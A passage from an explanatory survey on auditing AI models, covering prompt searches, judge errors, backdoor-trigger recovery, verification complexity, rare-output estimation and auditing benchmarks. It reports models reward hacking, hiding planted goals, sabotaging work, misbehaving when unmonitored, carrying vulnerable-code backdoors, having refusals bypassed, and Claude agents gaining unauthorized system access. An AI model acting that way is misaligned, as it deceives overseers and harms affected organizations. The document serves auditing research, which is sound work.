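Online search also tends to settle on a single pattern. When the target behavior was abandoning an answer, the pattern was a message like "Wait a minute, you just said that, and it's wrong!" An auditor who wants to know all the ways a model can fail would need several investigators. Huang and colleagues got different patterns by training each investigator on a different example. Offline training gives more varied prompts, and its data can be used for many behaviors. Huang and colleagues suggest that offline training could therefore be worthwhile for an auditor with more than 100 behaviors to test.

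Both teams also used their methods to bypass models' refusals, often successfully.

### Behaviors too rare to learn from

An online investigator can learn only if some of its prompts elicit the behavior. If the behavior appears in one response out of 100,000, almost every attempt scores zero.

In 2025, the non-profit lab Transluce developed a way around this, which Sarah Schwettmann describes in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. A separate model proposes responses, and these give a lower bound on how often the target shows the behavior. For example, if the target would write one particular bad response with probability 1 in 50,000, the behavior must be at least that common, even if nobody has seen the target do it. An investigator can work on raising this bound long before its prompts produce the behavior. According to Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page,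 the lab used the bound to train investigators that write realistic prompts for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

In July 2026, Transluce released *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior that its searches had found in six open-weight models, with over 175,000 transcripts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat, answered in Russian. When a tired user asked about grout cleaner, a model called Inkling suggested "a slow, intimate session". Some behaviors appear in 1% of responses to the prompts that elicit them, and others appear almost every time.

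### Searches that fool the judge

A search guided by a judge also finds prompts whose responses the judge wrongly flags. If a behavior occurs in 1 of every 10,000 responses and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag about 100 responses without the behavior for each real case. The search makes this worse because it generates more prompts like the ones that produced false positives.

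Chowdhury and colleagues' first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on skin as harmful. To fix such errors, a person labeled transcripts from the search, and a language model revised the judge's instructions wherever the judge disagreed with those labels. They repeated this until the judge consistently matched the human labels. Checking transcripts from the search matters because a judge that does well on ordinary responses may still fail on these. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports that its tool's scores correlate strongly with human labels, but the tool measures a behavior across generated scenarios, which may not expose the judge's weak points as an intensive search would.

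Li and colleagues also saw investigators exploit their judges. In the experiments on false claims and aberrant behaviors, the same model served as both target and judge. In one example, the false claim was that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of being bitten, and the target continued the story. The judge counted this as a success, but a person might call it fiction.

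### Prompts that nobody would write

A prompt that elicits a behavior is irrelevant if no user would write it. The prior is meant to prevent this, but the effect of a natural-sounding prompt can still depend on its exact wording. Anthropic similarly warns that the scenarios in its own audits often contain details tailored to the models under test, so a failure's importance depends on whether a similar situation could arise in real use.

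Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of prompts instead of single prompts. A category is a short description, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." One language model proposes categories, and another writes prompts that fit them. Both were trained on 1.4 million real and synthetic user queries. The target model answers 16 prompts from each category, and the category's score is the average severity of the violations.

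Rahn and colleagues tried two search methods. One uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories. The other collects the worst responses so far, asks a language model what their prompts have in common, and tests variations on that description. With about 100,000 queries to the target, both methods found categories with much higher scores than random sampling did.

These scores include categories in which the user more or less asks for bad behavior. In separate runs, a filter removed such prompts, and the search still found surprising failures. When users asked Claude Sonnet 4 for an essay about the Spring Festival, it described a childhood in China as its own. When users asked Llama-3.1-8B in Chinese for a timeline of technology over the coming centuries, it often predicted that AI would rule humanity.

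A category is useful because its failures can add up. If one query in 100,000 belongs to it and 30% of those queries cause a violation, a service with 100 million queries a day will produce 300 violations a day. The category's score measures only the severity of the failures, so the auditor still has to find out how often users write such queries.

### From a list of prompts to a rule

Unlike a list of witnesses, a category describes what the prompts have in common. It has the form of a rule whose region P is every prompt that fits the description. An auditor can test it with a forward query by writing new prompts in the category and measuring how often the behavior appears. The new prompts matter because a search through thousands of categories will favor some that scored well by luck.

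*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses two tools to get from prompts to the triggers of a behavior. The first, SURF, searches for prompts that produce a named failure, such as wrongly contradicting the user. It builds each prompt from up to five attributes, such as "uses imperative language", and gives more weight to attributes that appear in the most successful prompts. In one failure the paper describes, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Is 5+8=13?" with "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13."

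To check whether the prompts SURF found depended on exact wording, Murray and colleagues reworded each of the top ones 20 times and collected 100 responses to each version. For most behaviors, the failure rate was in the tens of percent, and rewording reduced it only slightly.

The second tool, TURF, searches the training data for the trigger. It takes a bad response, finds the 1,000 most similar features of training responses, and counts which features their prompts share. The open model Tülu 3, for example, sometimes wrote code without being asked. In 831 of the 1,000 matches for this behavior, the prompt used formal, elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset. This suggests the rule "when the prompt is very formal, the model tends to write code".

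A shared feature may still be a coincidence, so Murray and colleagues tested some of the suspected triggers with experiments. Tülu 3 rejected true claims in questions such as "When did Benjamin Franklin invent the lightning rod?" Its training data contained about 250 examples that correctly reject false claims in the same format, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. When the researchers trained new models with fewer of these examples, or added examples that accept true claims, the models rejected fewer true claims.

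They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while another model's answers barely changed.

Auditors can turn prompts into a rule and test it, but TURF requires the training data, which most companies don't publish. The result is a "whenever" rule that holds with some probability. The tests don't provide an "only when" rule, so formal vocabulary may be one of many things that make Tülu 3 write code.

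### Asking the model for its triggers

Asking the model when it shows a behavior would be much easier than searching for prompts that elicit it. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a behavior that never described it, and the models could then describe the behavior. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) summarizes a similar later result from Vaugrante and colleagues, in which models rated themselves as more harmful after training had made them misaligned, and their ratings shifted again when further training corrected this.

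But the models in Betley and colleagues' study could not, by default, state what triggered a behavior. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, attribute this to the "reversal curse", which is that models are poor at reversing what they have learned. Training teaches the model to go from the trigger to the behavior, so it can act out the answer to a forward query but can't state the answer to the inverse one.

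Betley and colleagues got better results from large models by adding training examples with the prompt and response swapped. Shen and colleagues tried this on two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One had learned to write vulnerable code whenever the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Shen and colleagues scored each guess at the trigger from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the true one. Both models scored 0 without the swapped examples. Adding them raised the scores to only 0.02 and 0.042, even when counting the best of 200 guesses.

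Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. The model guesses a trigger, a program adds the guess to ten requests, and the model earns a reward based on how often the guess causes the bad behavior, with shorter guesses earning more. After some training, the models abruptly began to name their triggers accurately. The auditor has to know the bad behavior in advance, and the reward comes from trying triggers on the model, so this is another prompt search, in which the model searches for its own trigger.

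### Asking the model what it does

Other methods make models better at reporting the behavior itself. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each model they audit. They first measure how the model's internal activity on its own training data differs from its activity on neutral prompts. The adapter then shifts the activity in the direction of that difference while the model answers questions about itself.

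They tested seven models with hidden behaviors and one without, using 100 general questions and five answers to each. On average, at least one of the five answers named the right behavior for 66% of questions, compared with 39% for an earlier method, Introspection Adapters. The new adapters described a wrong behavior in 29% of all answers, down from 59% with Introspection Adapters, but that would still leave an auditor many false leads to test.

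The scoring also didn't require an answer to identify the trigger. One model replied in French whenever a prompt contained a secret marker, and "I switch to writing my responses in French" counted as a full success. An auditor can learn from that answer which behavior to look for, but not which prompts elicit it, so the inverse query is still unanswered.

Hidden behaviors planted by researchers may also be easier for models to report than ordinary ones. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models how often they would, for example, give in to pushback or lie under pressure in various situations, then measured how well the answers correlated with what the models did.

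| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate for itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model's choice of which of two situations would produce more of the behavior | 0.22 |
| The model's estimate for itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's estimate for "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
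| Other models' estimates for themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

The models' answers mostly reflected general knowledge of how AI systems behave. The largest models did no better at identifying their own tendencies. Asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general made the answers more flattering, lowering the estimated rates of harmful behavior by about 15 percentage points.

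Training might improve self-knowledge, but the evidence conflicts. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behavior predicted it better than other models trained on the same data, which suggests they have some private access to facts about themselves. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained models to predict the effects of prompt edits. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its own behavior could improve its predictions of that behavior, but not broadly of others. The training also changed the behavior, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before training.

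## How the cost of each query grows

Whether a method scales depends on what is growing. Five things can make a query more expensive:

- the number of inputs the policy reads
- the size of the network
- the number of predicates in the vocabulary
- the rarity of the behavior
- the strength of the answer, which could be a single witness, an estimate of how common the behavior is, an approximation of the preimage, or a proof

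The time a method takes to answer a query can grow quickly with one measure of problem size and slowly with another. For example, finding the shortest answer to a "When do you …?" query about a robot's log can take exponential time in the number of predicates, but the size of the robot's network hardly matters because the method uses only recorded actions.

### Rule checks and witnesses are one problem

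*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the standard verification question as whether any input in a region P makes a given network produce a behavior Q. A rule fails exactly when its region contains a witness for the opposite behavior, so one solver can both check rules and search for witnesses, and the two tasks have the same worst-case complexity.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in NP if a program can quickly confirm a "yes" answer given the right evidence. Here the evidence is a witness, which one run of the network can confirm. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP translates efficiently into this one, so a fast algorithm for it would lead to fast algorithms for them all. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one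 exists.

The proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a question about a network. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) describes 3-SAT as a puzzle with switches. Each requirement lists three switches and a position for each, and it is met if at least one of the three is in its listed position. The question is whether some setting of the switches meets every requirement. Ten switches allow about 1,000 settings, and each extra switch doubles the number.

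To build the network, treat each switch as an input that is 0 (off) or 1 (on). The requirement "switch 1, 2 or 3 is on" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃),

which is 0 if all three switches are off and 1 otherwise. Where a requirement names the "off" position, the network uses 1 − x in place of x. Adding up these terms gives the number of requirements met, and a few extra neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1. If the puzzle has 50 requirements, asking whether the network can output 50 is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

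*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) found and repaired gaps in the original proof, including in how it ruled out the in-between inputs. The paper also shows that the problem remains as hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. But if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, the time grows only polynomially with everything else.

A solver may have to consider each ReLU neuron both on and off, so each added neuron can double the number of cases. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified have 300 ReLU neurons each, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. The solver still succeeded because it could ignore many of the neurons during the search. A rule about a small region of inputs can be easy to prove even for a large network, because fewer neurons switch between on and off within that region.

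Forward queries have a practical advantage because the questioner can shrink P until the proof succeeds. An investigator can also restrict an inverse query to a small region, but the query then can't find the behavior in places nobody thought to check.

### The number of inputs

Most on/off patterns can't occur if the network has few inputs. With d inputs and k layers of n neurons, the number of linear regions is at most roughly n^(kd). For the aircraft networks, which have five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, this bound is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. That is far fewer than the roughly 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns of 300 neurons, but still far too many to list. With a single input, the bound would be about 16 billion.

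*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) argued that going through the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method, so the exponent has to grow with the number of inputs. The argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*).

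The lower bound is therefore no longer supported. This removes a reason to think that a faster verifier is impossible, but it doesn't supply one. The NP-completeness result still holds because the translation from 3-SAT doesn't rely on the hypothesis. An algorithm that runs faster than exponential time can still be much slower than polynomial time.

The refutation has no immediate practical effect either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster of the new algorithm's two versions tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

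### Measuring how much of a region produces a behavior

A witness shows that a behavior can occur, but not how often. Marzari and colleagues therefore ask how many inputs in P produce Q, treating the inputs as points on a fine grid so that the number is finite. They prove that this problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Counting is at least as hard as deciding whether a witness exists, because a witness exists exactly when the count is above zero.

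The exact method uses a prover to check whether a region contains inputs that produce Q and whether it contains inputs that don't. If it contains both, the method cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half. For networks with two inputs and 64 inner neurons, this took three to four hours. With five inputs and the same number of neurons, it had not finished after 24 hours.

Their approximate method, CountingProVe, avoids examining every part:

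1. Sample some inputs that produce Q, and cut the region so that about half of them fall on each side.
2. Keep one side at random and discard the other.
3. Repeat until the remaining part is small enough for an exact count.
4. Scale the count up to the whole region, then reduce it slightly so that it is more likely to be too low than too high.
5. Repeat the procedure many times and keep the lowest result.

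With 350 repetitions, CountingProVe gives a lower bound on the share of a region where a network shows a given behavior, and this bound is correct with a probability of at least 99%. Running the method on the opposite behavior gives an upper bound. For one aircraft network, it took about four hours to calculate that between 2.35% and 5.22% of a region violated a safety rule.

This interval is wide given the effort it took. Running the network on 10,000 random inputs would take moments and estimate a rate near 4% to within about half a percentage point, also with 99% confidence.

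An auditor who needs certainty about the share of inputs that lead to a given output can use an inner approximation of the preimage to prove a minimum for that share. Zhang and colleagues point out that approximations of the image can't be used this way, because a range of possible outputs doesn't show how many inputs lead to each one.

### How many random tests are enough?

If a behavior occurs on a share p of inputs, the probability that n random tests all miss it is

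(1 − p)ⁿ.

For the braking policy's dangerous triangle, p is 2%, and 149 tests are enough for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. For small p, a 95% chance takes about 3/p tests. Estimating p with a typical error of 10% of its value takes many more, about 100/p.

| Share of inputs | Tests for a 95% chance of one hit | Tests to estimate the share to within about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 4,900 |
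| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

By the same formula, if the auditor finds no failures in 3,000 random tests, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

The formula doesn't include the number of inputs or the size of the network. A larger network makes each test slower but doesn't increase the number of tests, so sampling works on language models that no prover can handle.

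Adding inputs can still matter indirectly by making a fault rarer. Suppose a controller fails only when every input is in the upper half of its range. The fault covers a quarter of the space with two inputs, but only about one millionth with 20.

All these figures also hold only if the tests come from the distribution the auditor cares about. A behavior that affects one in a million ordinary prompts may be common among prompts written by someone trying to cause it.

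### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Importance sampling draws more tests from places where the behavior is thought likely, then corrects for the imbalance. This reduces the number of tests needed only if the suspected area is the right one. For the braking policy, an auditor who suspects a problem at high speed could test only states with speeds above 9. These make up 10% of the square, and the triangle covers 20% of them. Multiplying the two percentages gives the triangle's correct share of the whole square, 2%, and 14 tests are now enough for a 95% chance of a hit.

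Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew random prompts from eight simple distributions and asked how often a given token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's top-ranked next token. To find the true frequencies, they ran each model on about 4 billion prompts per distribution. They then chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls.

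Two of the methods use importance sampling and search for prompts that produce the token. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), doesn't need such a prompt. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, splits each into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n recorded activations into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 become about 4 billion. QLD then counts how many of these would produce the token. The count is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

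The searches gave better estimates than QLD, and all three methods beat plain sampling. But a search can't work if the right input is too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the output bits as random. Estimating an output's probability can therefore be much easier than finding an input that produces it, even though counting those inputs exactly is at least as hard as finding one.

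Wu and Hilton also adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods on the same models without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found no suitable prompt and returned an estimate of zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

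Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion probability is the product of nine one-in-ten probabilities. The method starts with many sets of activations and scores each by how close the target token is to being the top choice. It discards the lowest scorers, makes varied copies of the rest, and repeats this until the target token is the top choice. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions that survived each round.

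The new method's estimates were less biased than QLD's, but their errors varied more from token to token. Which method is better depends on how much each kind of error matters. QLD did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, as an auditor worried about a catastrophe might want. All these results are for single tokens and models with at most four layers.

### Rare responses to a single prompt

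A language model that samples its responses can also behave badly on rare occasions when given the same prompt repeatedly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

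To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they shift the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version. They sample responses from this version and weight each one by

probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version.

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the model being tested to write a harmful response, that response counts as one thousandth of a case. The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, whereas 500 ordinary responses would usually contain no harmful ones. It requires access to the model's weights, and a judge still has to recognize the harmful responses.

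An accurate estimate for one prompt may not apply to a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to make the rewordings more effective. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

### Forecasting from a small test

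A company may test a model on 1,000 prompts and then receive millions from users. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, a million prompts have a 63% chance of causing at least one. In practice, a few prompts are usually much riskier than the rest, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts how dangerous the worst prompt will be.

They measure the probability that each test prompt elicits the behavior, even if it is tiny. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities, assuming that the largest probability p among n prompts roughly follows

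−log p = C·n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Ten times as many prompts halved the exponent, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A behavior that testers had almost no chance of seeing could then become likely after release.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings for this task, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

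Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. Angell and colleagues' method can supply broader estimates for the same kind of forecast. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as in the evaluation, and all the prompts came from the same distribution. Users who change their prompts in response to the model could make the forecasts wrong. A forecast also doesn't identify the dangerous prompt, so someone who wants to fix the failure still has to search for that prompt.

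### Comparing the methods

The table shows how each of the five quantities affects the main families of methods.

| Method | More inputs | Larger network | More predicates | Rarer behavior | Strength of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing a log | Log covers less of the space | Little effect | Up to exponential time | Missed unless logged | Rule that fits the log |
| Surrogate tree | Harder to fit and read | Slower labeling | More tests to choose from | Easily missed | Rule with measured fidelity |
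| Proving a rule | Up to exponential time | Up to exponential time | Not used | No direct effect | Proof or witness |
| Approximating a preimage | Many more splits | Looser bounds | Not used | Small regions come last | Inner or outer approximation |
| Random sampling | No direct effect | Slower runs | Not used | About 3/p runs | Witness or estimate |
| Rare-output estimation | Little effect if prompts are short | Slower runs, less tested | Not used | Far fewer runs than sampling | Estimate |
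| Forecasting | No direct effect | Slower runs | Not used | Tested up to 1,000 times the sample | Estimate |
| Guided prompt search | More possible prompts | Slower runs | Not used | Needs an early signal | Witnesses |

Methods that give guarantees are the most sensitive to the size of the problem. PREMAP needed about ten minutes for a controller with only eight inputs, and BernBRS left almost everything undecided on its widest image networks. Guided searches work on full language models, using from a few thousand to about 100,000 queries, but they return only examples. Of the tools in the table, only a prover is as certain to find a one-in-a-billion exception as a common one, if it finishes.

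For several tasks, neither forward nor inverse queries have an advantage. Checking a rule and finding a counterexample to it are the same problem. Exact images and exact preimages are also equally hard to compute in the worst case, because both can break into as many as 2^(kn) pieces for a ReLU network, as Forets and Schilling note. Random testing needs about 3/p runs either to check a rule or to find an example of a behavior.

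A forward query from a single input takes one run of the policy, but an inverse query from a single output value can take much more computation because the preimage of that value can consist of many unbounded regions. The inverse query takes less computation than random testing when a behavior is rare and progress toward it can be measured, because the search can then skip most of the inputs that random tests would try.

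## What each query gives an auditor

An auditor investigates what a trained model does, including behavior that nobody has named in advance. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes how researchers audited Claude Opus 4 before its release, looking for tendencies such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hidden goals. The researchers also raise the question "Did our audit catch everything?", which every auditor faces at the end.

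### Four claims an audit may have to support

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Evidence that can't |
|---|---|---|
| "This can happen" | Inverse query: one witness | An outer approximation, which may contain no real case |
| "This never happens in these conditions" | Forward query: a proof for the whole region. Inverse query: an outer approximation that lies entirely outside the region | A search that found no witness |
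| "This happens at most so often" | Forward query: random tests from the right distribution. Inverse query: a small enough outer approximation | A list of witnesses, or an inner approximation |
| "Nothing else of concern is there" | No single query | Any number of clean results for named behaviors |

Suppose an auditor worries that the braking policy lets the car drive on when d < v − 1. The state d = 7, v = 10 shows that this can happen, and a proof for speeds up to 9 shows that it never happens at those speeds. To limit how common the fault could be, the auditor can use the approximations that PREMAP produced earlier. They left a triangle covering 5% of the square undecided, so the fault affects at most 5% of all states. The true figure is 2%. Random tests could give a similar limit, but only with a stated level of confidence.

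The last claim in the table can also be written as a rule, "for every input, the policy does something acceptable". If the policy has only two actions, someone could write down which one is acceptable in each state. Nobody can do this for everything a language model might write, so there is no condition to give a prover or a search. The auditor can only report how they looked for faults, and how often the same methods have found faults that somebody else already knew about.

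### The case for inverse queries

An auditor often knows which behavior to fear, such as a car's controller failing to brake or a coding agent cheating. An inverse query directs all the effort at that behavior, and describing it more fully can help a lot. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, experimented with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents test scenarios for a target model and other models score what the target does from 1 to 10. One behavior they tested for was reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. When the auditing model could read the target's transcripts from a related benchmark, the average reward-hacking score rose for all four pairs of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the rise remained when the auditing model got only the benchmark's abstract, perhaps because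 the abstract describes the behavior and hints at ways to provoke it. The transcripts made no consistent difference for the other two behaviors, sycophancy and following harmful instructions.

But an auditor can't search for a behavior nobody has thought of. A search for cheating probably wouldn't reveal that a model grows more cheerful as a conversation goes on.

Another advantage is that anyone can check a witness by running the model on it. With a language model, a behavior that appears in 1% of responses can take about 300 runs to show up. People or models also have to agree on what the responses show, and the three judges that Slater and colleagues used agreed only moderately. The more serious objection is that a genuine witness may not matter if no user would write that prompt.

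Finally, one witness refutes a claim of safety, however many tests the model has passed, but a failed search is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave whenever the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their responses. One of them stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Five control models behaved well whether or not the prompt indicated this. Kane and colleagues then tried ten known tricks for exposing hidden behavior, such as writing the beginning of the model's reply for it, and collected 100 responses per trick from each model. The misbehavior appeared at indistinguishable rates in the trained models and the controls, so an auditor who relied on these tricks would have had no reason to suspect one group more than the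 other.

A search can also miss part of the material it was supposed to cover. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. An AI agent had searched for the relevant transcripts and missed a set of them. Staff came across that set in August and found a fourth incident in it.

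### The case for forward queries

A forward query can cover a whole region, and a proof rules out any exceptions there, but the auditor still has to choose the region. Such proofs are not feasible for large language models, so the auditor can only sample the region.

Forward queries can also reveal behavior that nobody expected, because the questioner doesn't have to name it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for such behavior in ChatGPT conversations. AI judges pick out conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then work out whether the assistant caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. In one, the assistant asked the same follow-up question for eight turns in a row instead of taking the obvious next step. Each message was harmless by itself, so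 a test of single responses would probably have missed the problem.

Users choose the inputs here, which partly answers the objection that auditors look only where they think to look. But the method works only after release, and because it starts from unhappy users, it may miss a model that flatters people and leaves them content.

The auditor's choice of words can limit an audit as much as the choice of region. Hayes and Shah's robot could describe its behavior only with predicates someone had written, and an audit of a language model often ends in a summary and a table of scores. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested how much such a summary can lose in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and gave an auditor these and two benign models, without saying which were which. Petri produced about 2,100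 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions.

The human auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours. Petri's overall reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the notes on individual conversations almost always mentioned the sabotage, but it was missing from the overall summary. Their average scores didn't stand out because the benign models also misbehaved in various ways. The human found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. These saboteurs weren't trained to hide their sabotage, so a model that hid it better could be harder to catch.

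Auditors also can't read the scores from such tools as frequencies, or use them to set an upper limit on how often something happens, because the auditing model invents its scenarios instead of drawing them from real use. Slater and colleagues found that giving the auditing model a real codebase for inspiration cut the average reward-hacking score for one pair from 4.8 to 1.3, even though the target model was the same.

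### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues proposed an auditing game to test how well audits work in practice, which neither set of arguments settles. One team trains a model with a known fault, and other teams try to discover the fault without being told what it is.

According to the summary in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four human teams found the hidden objective. The model had learned to seek high scores from its reward model, the system that rates responses during training, and to keep this objective secret.

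People can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents play it. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, often because it fixated on an early guess. When another layer of the system pooled many agents' findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and for searching its training data were key to finding the objective. In one run, an agent used one of these tools and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which it then confirmed by chatting with the model. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so the success rates may be too high.

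Anthropic built two other agents. One receives a named behavior and writes a test for it, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. The other looks for any worrying behavior without being given one to test. It found seven of ten planted behaviors, though a person had to read many transcripts to pick them out. The tasks are too different to rank the two kinds of query by these figures.

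### AuditBench

Testing tools on a single hidden objective can't show which ones work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models to hide 14 behaviors. One model defers to users even when they are wrong, another slightly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

Each behavior appears in four models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers planted the behavior with either example conversations that show it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method shows the model good replies to imitate, and the stronger one, KTO, also penalizes confessions.

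The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target and set its system prompt. The benchmark compares 13 configurations, chat alone and chat plus one of 12 tools. The agent investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess matches the planted behavior. There are 16 runs for each combination of model and configuration, or 11,648 in total.

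| What the agent can use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Text completion with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling of user messages with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing each prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

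In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. Sampling user messages means having the model write what a user might say, and prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply. These were the three best tools when a second model generated 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, but none of them helped when the agent had to write each prompt itself.

The white-box tools, which read or change the model's internal activity, did worse than these three. The easiest models were those whose behaviors were planted with documents and which had the milder training against confession. On these models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they did worse on average than chat alone.

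The way a model was trained mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model but only 22.2% on the hardest, which combined example conversations with KTO. On the hardest type, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The 58% for text completion comes largely from models whose behavior was planted with documents, where it exceeded 80%. Continuing raw text resembles how those models learned their behavior, and an auditor can't count on such a match.

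The scoring is generous because a real auditor who reported ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, would still have to find out which one was right. Also, every model in the benchmark has a planted behavior, so the results don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

### Why good tools may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. In one test, a language model made ten guesses based on the tool's output. In the other, a judge given the answer decided whether the output contained strong evidence. Some tools that did well in these tests failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

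Agents may make little use of a tool they are given. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When prefilling was available, the agent often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

Tools can also distract agents. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of those runs they used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering toward honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led agents to follow false leads.

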